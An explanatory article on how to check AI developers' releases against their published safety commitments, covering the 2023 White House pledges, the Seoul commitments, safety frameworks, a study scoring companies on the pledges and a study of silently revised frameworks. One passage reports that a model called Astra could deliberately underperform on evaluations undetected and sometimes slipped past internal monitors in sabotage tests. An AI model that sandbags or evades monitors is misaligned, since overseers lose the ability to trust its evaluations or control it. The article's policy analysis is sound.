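# Consistency between AI developers' stated safety commitments and their released systems

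## What does it mean for a released AI system to match its developer's promises?

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, publish statements about how they will test their models, when they will hold one back and what they will tell the public. A safety commitment is a statement in which the developer binds itself to a safety practice, in strong words ("must", "will not") or weak ones ("may", "where appropriate"). A system is released when people outside the company can first use it, even if only selected customers get access or the developer calls it a preview. Checking whether a release matches its developer's promises means comparing what the company committed to do with what it had done by the time of release.

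The question arises because developers mostly write these rules themselves, apply them to their own products and then report on the result.

### Where developers make commitments

Some commitments are pledges to governments. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups them under safety, security and trust. The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to guard the files that make up a trained model, and to publish reports on new models. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted the same day that the pledges did not name an auditor or anyone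 to hold the companies to account.

The pledges also had a scope clause, which could exclude a release regardless of what the developer did. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September text instead compared new models with each company's own most advanced model. A company that trailed the leaders would therefore owe a report on its best model yet under the September wording, but not under the original wording.

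The next large pledge came at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed, including Google, Microsoft, Samsung Electronics, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, and the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that others had joined by February 2025. According to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, each signatory promised to publish a policy on severe risks before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme", signatories would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly.

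The Seoul signatories promised to write safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on severe risks, stating which model capabilities trigger which tests and protections. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. The underlying idea is usually called an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons.

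A hypothetical developer, Larch, promises in its framework that if a model breaks into three or more of Larch's ten practice networks without human help, Larch will not release it until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to defeat its refusals and Larch has fixed what they found. Three break-ins is the capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which further protection is required. The model's trained refusals are the safeguard, a measure meant to prevent harm, and the 200 hours of testing check whether it works. If Larch's next model breaks into four networks, Larch must meet these conditions before releasing it, and anyone with the test results and the testers' timesheets can tell whether it did.

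Real frameworks have the same structure but use fewer numbers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Before deployment, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

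According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in a coming model, Astra, and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated the model Critical, the first it had placed at that level. The company reported that it had delayed "parts of" Astra's development and release, and it judged the new safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later. Whether delaying parts of the work satisfies the rule to halt depends on which version of the rule applied that summer and on when OpenAI had specified the safeguards.

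Around a release, the developer also publishes a system card (or model card), which reports on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, covers tests under the company's safety policies and the model's cybersecurity skills, alignment and welfare. Developers revise these cards after publication. OpenAI (2026), for instance, added an appendix about a new agent product to the card for GPT-6 Astra nearly four weeks after the release.

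Developers also publish rules for how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They publish usage policies too, which list what customers may not do. A usage policy mainly binds the customer, and it becomes a commitment by the developer only where the developer promises to enforce it, for example by closing accounts. Executives also make statements in interviews and signed essays, usually in looser language.

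Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address this law and European rules. OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing several models without assigning the risk tiers set out in the new document. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance.

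### Promises, claims and aspirations

Each of these documents includes statements that are not promises. A single page may contain a promise about future conduct, a claim about present fact and an aspiration. Only the promises and claims can be consistent or inconsistent with a release.

When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release". Readers can check this promise by looking for the findings with each later frontier release.

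A claim differs from a promise because it describes the system. Before Astra came out, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model into forbidden help), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had not promised that rate, but the figure is either true or false of the product people can now use.

OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed on 30 November 2026, opens with an aspiration, the "core belief" that AI should maximise human empowerment. It is hard to imagine a release that would contradict or confirm this.

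The grammar of a sentence is a poor guide to whether it is a promise. In the 2023 pledges, the companies "commit generally to" empowering their trust and safety teams and protecting children, which is worded as a promise but has almost no specific content. OpenAI writes "We do not deploy" of models that reach the High threshold without sufficient safeguards. This looks like a description of habit, but in a published policy it can only sensibly function as a promise. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI states that it "may" seek input from outside experts, which it can't breach whether it asks them or not. A few pages earlier, the same document sets a firm rule that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company does not deploy the model without further mitigation.

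Anthropic's policy mixes promises with other kinds of statements. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 2026, has one chapter of recommendations for the whole industry and separate chapters on the company's safety roadmap and its risk reports. An industry-wide recommendation is not a promise by any developer, so a checker needs to know which chapter a sentence comes from.

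Claims about the present can also be hard to verify. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity testing. The downgrade is informative, but outsiders can't directly measure whether the risk is low. They can check whether the company ran the tests it cites and whether it reported the results accurately.

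### The four possible findings

A consistency finding is a judgement of one release against one promise or claim. There are four possible findings, and the case of Larch, whose model crossed the threshold, can illustrate all of them.

- Larch met its commitment if the records show at least 200 hours of outside testing, and the repairs, before the first customer got access.
- Larch breached it if the records show 90 hours. It also breached it if the testers did their full 200 but finished a week after release.
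- Larch has not shown that it met the commitment if it releases the model and publishes nothing about the testing. It may have done everything it promised.
- Nobody can judge the matter if Larch had only ever written "appropriate external testing". Ninety hours might be appropriate. So might nine.

Finding that a promise was "not shown" to be kept is different from finding that it was breached. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House pledges, a zero meant that their search found no sufficient public documentation. They note that the companies never agreed to publish proof, except under the pledge on public reporting. A company may also have good reason to withhold details of how it protects its model files, since those details could help a thief.

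Whether a developer's silence shows that it broke a promise therefore depends on what it promised. The 2023 signatories promised reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope", including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. If a model plainly falls within scope and the developer publishes no report, it has broken that promise. If a developer says nothing about a programme to detect disloyal staff, it may have kept its commitment, but this has not been shown. The Seoul text leaves somewhat less room for silence, because the signatories agreed to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their commitments. However, they made a wide exception for information that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial matters to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

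There is no clear line between a vague promise and an aspiration, and probably no definition will provide one. "Commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" names something the company is to do, so it seems fair to call it a promise, but it sets no standard for judging whether the company kept it. A checker can supply a standard, such as a minimum budget or a veto over launches, but the verdict then depends partly on the checker's choice.

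### A kept promise is not a safe model

Whether a developer kept its promises is weak evidence of how dangerous its model is. If Larch released its model after 190 hours of testing in which nobody found a flaw, it would break its promise, but the model might be harmless. If Larch had instead set its threshold for extra testing at breaking into ten networks out of ten, it could release a model that breaks into nine without extra testing and still keep its promise.

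xAI provides an example close to this second case. Its framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's evidence, Gallagher reports that xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time on the test and so met the rule. She makes a similar complaint about the document that Anthropic wrote to satisfy California's law. She alleges that Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass, and that an auditor would therefore probably find that Anthropic follows it.

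When a strict promise takes effect only if a test comes out a certain way, the burden of keeping it puts pressure on whoever interprets the test. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

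Astra is a more ordinary case, in which the developer said it had met its own framework but reported mixed findings about the model. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, OpenAI reported that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor and stays more reliably within its authorised limits. It also reported that Astra had become harder to monitor. When testers pushed the model to evade oversight, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Even if every safeguard the framework required was in place, a reader would still have to weigh those findings to judge how dangerous the model is.

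Consistency is still worth checking because governments, customers and other developers plan around what a company says it will do, and they need to know whether they can rely on those statements.

### Matching words to releases, and words to beliefs

Developers and governments also expect safety statements to build public trust. In 2023 the White House wrote that companies have a duty to "earn the people's trust" and that robust red-teaming is essential for public confidence. OpenAI's framework has a chapter titled "Building trust". Critics such as Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion that a company is taking significant action when it is changing nothing.

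To check whether a release matches its developer's promises, one uses documents and tests to establish what was promised and when, what the developer did, and how the system behaves. Finding out whether the promises change what people believe requires comparing people who saw a statement with similar people who did not, ideally assigned at random. System cards cannot substitute for that comparison. The scoring by Wang and colleagues is careful about evidence but does not include one, so their remark about illusion remains a hypothesis.

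Larch could keep every promise without the public hearing of it, or break them all and still be widely admired for its caution. A record of kept promises is therefore not evidence that anyone understands the technology better or trusts the right company. Proof that a safety statement raises trust would also not be evidence that the statement is true.

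## How is a safety promise turned into something that can be checked?

A checker can seldom compare a safety commitment directly with a release. The checker first has to work out seven things from the commitment's wording: who is making the promise, which system it covers, what triggers it, what action it requires, when the action is due, how strong the obligation is, and what evidence would be enough to show that the developer kept it. Vague wording can leave any of these unclear.

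### One promise in seven parts

Larch, the invented developer with the ten practice networks, could have written its promise more loosely: "Before releasing a new frontier model with significant cyber capabilities, Larch will have independent experts test its safeguards robustly, where appropriate." Suppose everyone agrees on these facts. In March, Larch gave fifty banks access to a model that had broken into four of the ten networks. In April, a security firm, which Larch paid, spent 90 hours attacking the model's refusals. In May, Larch put the model on general sale.

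| Part | Larch's words | How far a checker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Larch" | Clear, although a cloud company reselling the model has promised nothing |
| System covered | "a new frontier model" | Clear for Larch's most capable model yet, unclear for an update or a smaller version |
| Trigger | "significant cyber capabilities" | The check stops: four networks out of ten may or may not be significant |
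| Required action | "independent experts test its safeguards robustly" | An outside firm did test. The check stops at "robustly", and perhaps at "independent", since Larch paid |
| Deadline | "before releasing" | Clear once "release" has a definition |
| Strength | "will", "where appropriate" | "Will" binds Larch, and "where appropriate" lets it off |
| Sufficient evidence | (nothing) | The check stops: Larch has not said whether it owes a test report, timesheets or a blog post |

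The case against Larch is strongest on the deadline, because the tests came a month late if release means the first use by anyone outside the company. But Larch can answer that four networks out of ten is not "significant", so the promise never applied. If that fails, it can still appeal to the words "where appropriate". The check therefore doesn't settle whether Larch kept its promise, even though everyone agrees about what happened.

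A vague trigger, the condition that puts a promise into effect, weakens the promise more than a vague action does. The developer can do nothing and claim that the condition was never met, whereas if only the action is vague, it still has to point to something it did.

Larch's stricter promise, with three break-ins as the trigger and 200 hours of testing as the requirement, fixes most of this, but it does not specify who counts as an outside tester or which records Larch must keep. Larch could resolve the question of records by adding that the testing firm will publish its hours and findings on the day of release. Precise promises have a drawback, because nobody can write down today the right test for a model that will exist in two years, and 200 hours might be far too many for one model and too few for another. A developer that wants to keep some discretion could name the person who decides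 and require written reasons before release. Outsiders could then check whether someone made the decision in time, though not whether it was wise.

The White House pledges have similar gaps. In the July 2023 text, the companies committed to developing a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for all major public releases of new models within scope. The text sets no deadline, so read literally, it would let a company build an excellent testing programme, run it after launch and still keep its word. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House fact sheet for the September signatories, instead describes the same pledge as a commitment to test systems "before their release". Someone checking compliance against the fact sheet could therefore find breaches that they would not find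 using the full text.

The pledges also have no clear end date. The companies "intend" them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force, but nobody is responsible for announcing when that happens.

### The White House pledges as thirty questions

Wang and colleagues had to fill gaps like these for all eight commitments. They turned verbatim phrases from the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment. The sentence in which companies "commit generally to" several good causes became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers then wrote a criterion for each indicator. For example, a company empowers its trust and safety team if it names such a team and its documents indicate that the team has adequate resources or the authority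 to deal with risks. The pledge contains no such test, so here the researchers decided what a company must do and what evidence is enough to show it.

The researchers assessed 16 companies on 30 indicators, making 480 judgements in all. For each company they collected blog posts, technical reports, model cards, policies and bug bounty pages (offers to pay outsiders who report flaws). They then ran a standard query for every company and indicator through the search service Perplexity to find anything they had missed. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They argued that this was fairer because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama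 3.3. The assessment is narrower than a general scorecard such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, because it covers only the commitments the companies signed.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. They averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to find and report flaws. Every company got the point for reporting its model's capabilities, which the market rewards anyway, but none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

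Six of the companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. These six averaged 74%, compared with 39% for the other ten. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 42.5% for those that signed in September. The two comparisons involve largely the same companies, so they are not separate evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the early signatories' businesses better. That seems likely, because many of the indicators are designed for companies that train their own large models.

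### What a zero means

A zero means that public evidence is missing, so it can indicate a breach only where the company had promised to publish. Wang and colleagues count one such promise, the sixth commitment, on public reporting. The first commitment arguably contains another, because the companies promised to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in their transparency reports. If both count, at most ten of the 30 indicators are covered by a promise to publish, three on red-teaming and seven on reporting.

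The researchers published a reason for every judgement, so readers can sort the zeros by reason. The last column below gives the score each company would have if it had kept every promise it never agreed to document.

| Company | Points out of 30 | Zeros with no promise to publish ("not shown") | Zeros with a promise to publish (possible breach) | Score if every "not shown" was kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
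| OpenAI | 25 (83%) | 3 | 2 | 28 (93%) |
| Anthropic | 24 (80%) | 6 | 0 | 30 (100%) |
| Meta | 20 (67%) | 7 | 3 | 27 (90%) |
| Apple | 4 (13%) | 17 | 9 | 21 (70%) |

Apple's record could lie anywhere between dismal and mediocre. OpenAI and Anthropic change places, because both of OpenAI's possible breaches concern reporting and Anthropic has none. (In one version of the paper the running text puts Anthropic and Microsoft level with OpenAI at 83%. The points in the company tables add up to 80% and 73%, and the 74% average for Frontier Model Forum members fits these lower figures.)

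Even the possible breaches are less clear than they look. OpenAI lost one point because the o1 system card described several safety challenges but did not set out the model's limitations comprehensively. It lost the other because its usage policies list forbidden uses but no appropriate ones. In the pledge, the companies "commit to publish reports", but the reports "should include" these items. A report with a thin or missing section is a poor one, but whether it breaks the pledge depends on whether "should" is read as a requirement.

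Apple's zero for reporting safety evaluations is even stranger, because the scorers noted that Apple did report some, including responses to adversarial prompts and human ratings of harmful output. Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Microsoft lost the same point because their published safety tests did not cover severe risks such as chemical or biological weapons, so the scorers probably applied that standard to Apple too. The standard is a defensible reading of a pledge that mentions "dangerous capabilities", but a company could reasonably have read the pledge differently.

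The method cannot record a breach that a company does not document itself. The scorers gave credit for constructive steps "even if companies simultaneously demonstrated contravening behavior". Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point therefore means that a company has described a suitable activity, though it may also have done things that undercut the promise.

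Another way to learn what companies haven't disclosed is to ask them. Melissa Heikkilä did this for MIT Technology Review in 2024, and six of the seven original signatories replied, though their replies are still the companies' own accounts. Wang and colleagues report that their findings largely agree with hers. She too found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting.

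### Choices inside the score

Yes-or-no scoring doesn't show how much a company did. Google got the point for reporting limitations with a short section at the end of its technical report, and Cohere got it by listing the languages its model supports. OpenAI's longer discussion of safety problems earned nothing. Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI each got the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, although the pledge covers every major release. The researchers concede that binary indicators may be reductive, but they used them to make the judgements less subjective. They also released the reasons for their scores so that others could score differently.

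Splitting a sentence into indicators can also change what it requires. In the fourth commitment, companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Either would fulfil the promise, but the rubric has one indicator for each, so a company that did only one got half marks. Inflection started a bounty programme but lost a point because it had no existing programme to extend. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept this commitment, and its average score rises from 34% to 50%.

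Some companies got points for promises that did not apply to them. The companies averaged 92% on watermarking (marking AI-made images and audio so that people can recognise them), the highest average for any commitment. At least seven of them got full marks because their flagship models make neither images nor audio. Companies whose models do make images or audio averaged about 84%, so they still did better on watermarking than on other commitments, but by a smaller margin.

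In the detailed scores, Palantir receives all three points for protecting model weights because, to the researchers' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. The headline figures for protecting model weights, an average of 17% with eleven companies scoring zero, exclude those points. Including them raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. They also account for the difference between the overall average of 53% and the 52% in an earlier version. In total, Palantir received seven of its 14 points for questions that did not apply to it. Excluding those questions lowers its overall score from 47% to 30%.

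Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, has more than twice the influence of model-weight security, with three. That ratio follows from how many phrases the researchers found in each commitment, rather than from anything the White House proposed. Giving each of the eight commitments equal weight instead would leave OpenAI first, at 85%, but Microsoft would overtake Google, by 73.5% to 72%. These changes are small, and Apple would still score poorly under any plausible weighting. The broad groups therefore seem reliable, but the order within them probably means little.

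Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each, and agreed on 363 (75.6%). All the researchers then discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score. The paper describes this as substantial agreement, though two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so the figure is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. There were about seven disputed judgements per company, enough to move a score by more than twenty percentage points if they all went one way. The researchers also refined their criteria as they scored and found disagreements, which makes the final judgements more consistent but means that the rules were not fixed before anyone saw the evidence.

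They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous pledges and to company documents that vary in detail, and the published reasons for the scores support this. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for red-teaming across every listed risk. Google missed it because its tests did not cover how the model interacts with other systems and tools. The stated reason for Anthropic's point mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tools. Anthropic may well have run such tests, but a reader cannot tell from that reason why Google and Anthropic got different scores.

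### One pledge with two scopes

The companies also signed different texts, one from July and one from September, but the rubric scores all 16 companies on the July wording. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), measures new models against each signatory's own best model instead of the industry frontier. It also commits companies to give significant attention to the listed red-teaming risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a qualification that the July text doesn't have.

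Adobe signed in September, and its flagship in the study was the image generator Firefly Image 3. It scored zero for covering the full list of risks, which includes a model's capacity to copy itself. But Adobe never promised to cover the full list, and under the text it signed, it could fairly reply that self-copying is not relevant to an image generator. This does not excuse the lack of any published evidence on relevant risks, such as bias.

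The July scope clause causes the opposite difficulty, because it may exclude the model being tested. Wang and colleagues justify scoring flagship models partly on the grounds that the September version names several of them, but the July version is the one that names them. It lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and others as the level a new model has to exceed before the pledges apply to it. Microsoft signed that version, and the study judged it on Phi-4, a small language model. If Phi-4 was not more powerful overall than GPT-4 and the other listed models, Microsoft owed no report on it. Removing the seven reporting indicators leaves Microsoft with 17 points out of 23, or 74%, almost the same as its original 73%, but it also removes two zeros for reporting that looked like possible breaches.

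The word "current" is also ambiguous. If "the current industry frontier" means the frontier of July 2023, nearly every leading model since then is in scope. If the frontier moves with each release, a company has to produce a report only when it takes the lead. The July text lists examples from 2023, which favours the first reading, but it introduces them with "e.g.", so they don't settle the question.

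### Writing promises that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from the exercise. Commitments should be precise, stating the goal and what evidence would show it has been met. They should target particular companies or a particular role in the supply chain, so that firms that mostly don't build models don't promise to protect model files. They should also be publicly verifiable, for example through a report six months after signing on what the company did about each commitment.

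Two existing documents come close to what the researchers want. The White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse give Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms. Anthropic has a web page listing its commitments beside the actions it has taken on each. The researchers praise the page but do not treat it as proof. They have good reason to be cautious about such self-assessments. Meta, for example, claimed that it had met the pledge to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting.

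They also hope progress reports would clarify whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour. To show a change, a report would have to record what a company was already doing when it signed, as well as what it did afterwards. Two of Meta's points, for climate research and for AI education, rest on pages Meta published in 2022, the year before it signed anything.

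## Which version of a promise should a release be judged against?

xAI's rule against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, which Grok 4.1 Thinking narrowly met, lasted until June 2026. The company then replaced the number with a general statement that it decides whether each risk is acceptable. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers edit their safety frameworks, found no explanation from xAI. If xAI had released a model that lied 60% of the time in May 2026, it would have broken its own policy. If it had waited until July, there would have been no number to break.

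A release can comply with the policy in force that day and still break an earlier version that the public was told about. This matters most when the developer already knows its test results when it changes the policy. Suppose a developer called Larch finds on 1 March that its new model can break into four practice networks. Larch's framework at that time requires 200 hours of outside testing for any model that breaks into three or more. On 10 March Larch raises the threshold to five, and on 20 March it releases the model without the testing. The release complies with the revised framework, even though the earlier version would have required the testing.

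### Three possible dates

The text in force at release is the natural place to start. It is usually easy to identify, and developers reserve the right to revise their frameworks, as the Seoul signatories did. This text can show whether a company follows its own current rules, but in Larch's case it would miss what matters most.

A promise about training can be judged only against the text in force during training. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, included a promise to pause training if a model reached certain capabilities before the matching security was in place. Comparing the text from the training period with the release-day text also shows whether the rules changed while the company was building the model. But outsiders seldom know when training started and stopped, and the rules can change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between 24 February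 and 8 July 2026, so a model trained over those months would fall under five texts.

The original pledge shows how far a company has moved from what it first told the public, which matters to people who took a job or supported a law because of it. But it is a poor test of whether the company broke its promise, because the original rule may have been a bad one. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company first promised comprehensive tests every three months, then relaxed this in 2024 because the schedule led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. Someone who held Anthropic to the 2023 text would fault it for a change that may have improved its testing.

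A workable rule is to judge each promise by the text in force when the promised act was due. A promise about training is judged by the text in force during training, and a promise about release by the text on release day. The checker reports any earlier material change separately, with its date. In Larch's entry, the checker would report that the release met the text of 20 March but would have breached the text of 9 March.

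Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a real example of this. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical forum post from that month, noted that Opus 4 was the first model to trigger the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a set of safeguards that includes stronger defences against misuse for weapons and theft of the model's files. On 14 May, about a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The previous text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

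Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some colleagues thought the aim was to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model. He considers that unrealistic in the time they had. The release may therefore have met the policy as worded on 14 May but not as worded the day before. Anthropic announced the change and said it made it because the few employees capable of such a theft did not significantly affect the risk.

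### Keeping the old text

These comparisons require the old text, and developers do not always keep it online. A careful checker saves each version on the day it appears and asks a public archive, such as the Internet Archive, to save it too. The archive's copy has a date that neither the developer nor the checker controls. Fourteen of the documents in Zhu's collection came from there.

The checker also computes a hash of each file, a short string that a standard formula (Zhu used SHA-256) derives from the file's contents. Changing even one comma produces a different hash, so two people can compare hashes to check whether they have the same file without reading it. A hash cannot show what changed or whether it matters, so the checker also needs a line-by-line comparison of the two texts, often called a redline.

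Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with a changed one under the same name or web address. Most of the changes were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but two were material, both in Meta's framework. Version 1.1, which Meta published in February 2025, covered models that would match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. By late March a different file, also labelled version 1.1, covered only models that would exceed them. Two people citing "Meta's framework, version 1.1" could therefore disagree about whether it covered a model that only matched the most advanced ones, even if each had read their own copy correctly.

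Anthropic archives more than most developers. Its website keeps past versions of the policy, many with redlines, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the wording of safety goals that the company has completed or changed. However, Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document. Readers can still see the company's summary of the changes, but they can't check it against the withdrawn versions.

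### How much do developers disclose when they revise?

Zhu's September 2026 study covers the safety frameworks of twelve developers. It includes 43 framework versions, counting replaced files, and nine related documents. Zhu took twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from the seven developers that had issued at least two, and traced each commitment from the older text to the newer one. Zhu classified each of the resulting 710 entries as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document or new. Zhu called a change material if it altered the promise's scope, its trigger, who has to act, how strongly the wording binds, what the company discloses or what a test result leads to.

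For each material change, Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. The test was whether someone who had read only that account would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There were three possible answers:

- **Announced.** Meta had promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. It now allows release with sufficient safeguards, and it stated this in its changelog.
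- **Partly announced.** Microsoft now reviews its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six. In its changelog it wrote only that it was "adjusting the update cadence".
- **Silent.** OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to models for testing. Only an optional clause on outside evaluation survives, and OpenAI left the change out of its twelve-item changelog.

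The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company did not identify in its account of the revision. Partly announced changes count as silent in the strict rate but not in the lenient rate. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates cover the other eight pairs, which contain 392 material changes.

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 252 ÷ 392 = 64%

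Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
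| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

These totals leave out five smaller revisions for which Anthropic published a redline. Zhu scores those revisions at zero because a redline shows every edit. Zhu traced one of them in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Someone who read only Anthropic's prose summaries would have missed two of the five. The redline showed those two changes, but nothing Anthropic published stated their direction.

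The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. When Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Longer explanations did not clearly disclose more of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was about 14,000 words long, yet it left the second-highest number of changes entirely unmentioned. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more changes, but eight revisions are too few to establish that.

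### Weaker promises, and vaguer descriptions of them

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. This figure covers only old promises, so it doesn't show whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker. Counting all 173 new commitments as strengthenings would lower the share to 48%, though that is surely too generous, since some of them bind the company to very little. Zhu also counted changes that went both ways as weakenings, but leaving them out only lowers the share from 75% to 70%.

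Under the strict standard, companies made 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54) silently. Under the lenient standard, the rates were close, at 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore more likely to describe a weakening than a strengthening too vaguely for readers to tell what had changed, but not much more likely to leave it out altogether. The gap runs the same way in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those contain only two or four strengthenings, and changes within one revision are not independent. The pattern is suggestive, but a few more revisions could change it.

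The coding also warrants caution. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other human coded the changes independently. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, assisted with the first round of coding and did the repeat rounds. Two other Claude models coded a sample and agreed well with Zhu on whether a change was material, but poorly on whether the company had announced it. Agreement on the announcement question was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

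This affected the lenient rate most. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It seems fairly safe to conclude that a reader of the companies' own accounts would miss the substance of at least half of the material changes in these eight revisions. It is much less certain how many changes the companies failed to mention at all.

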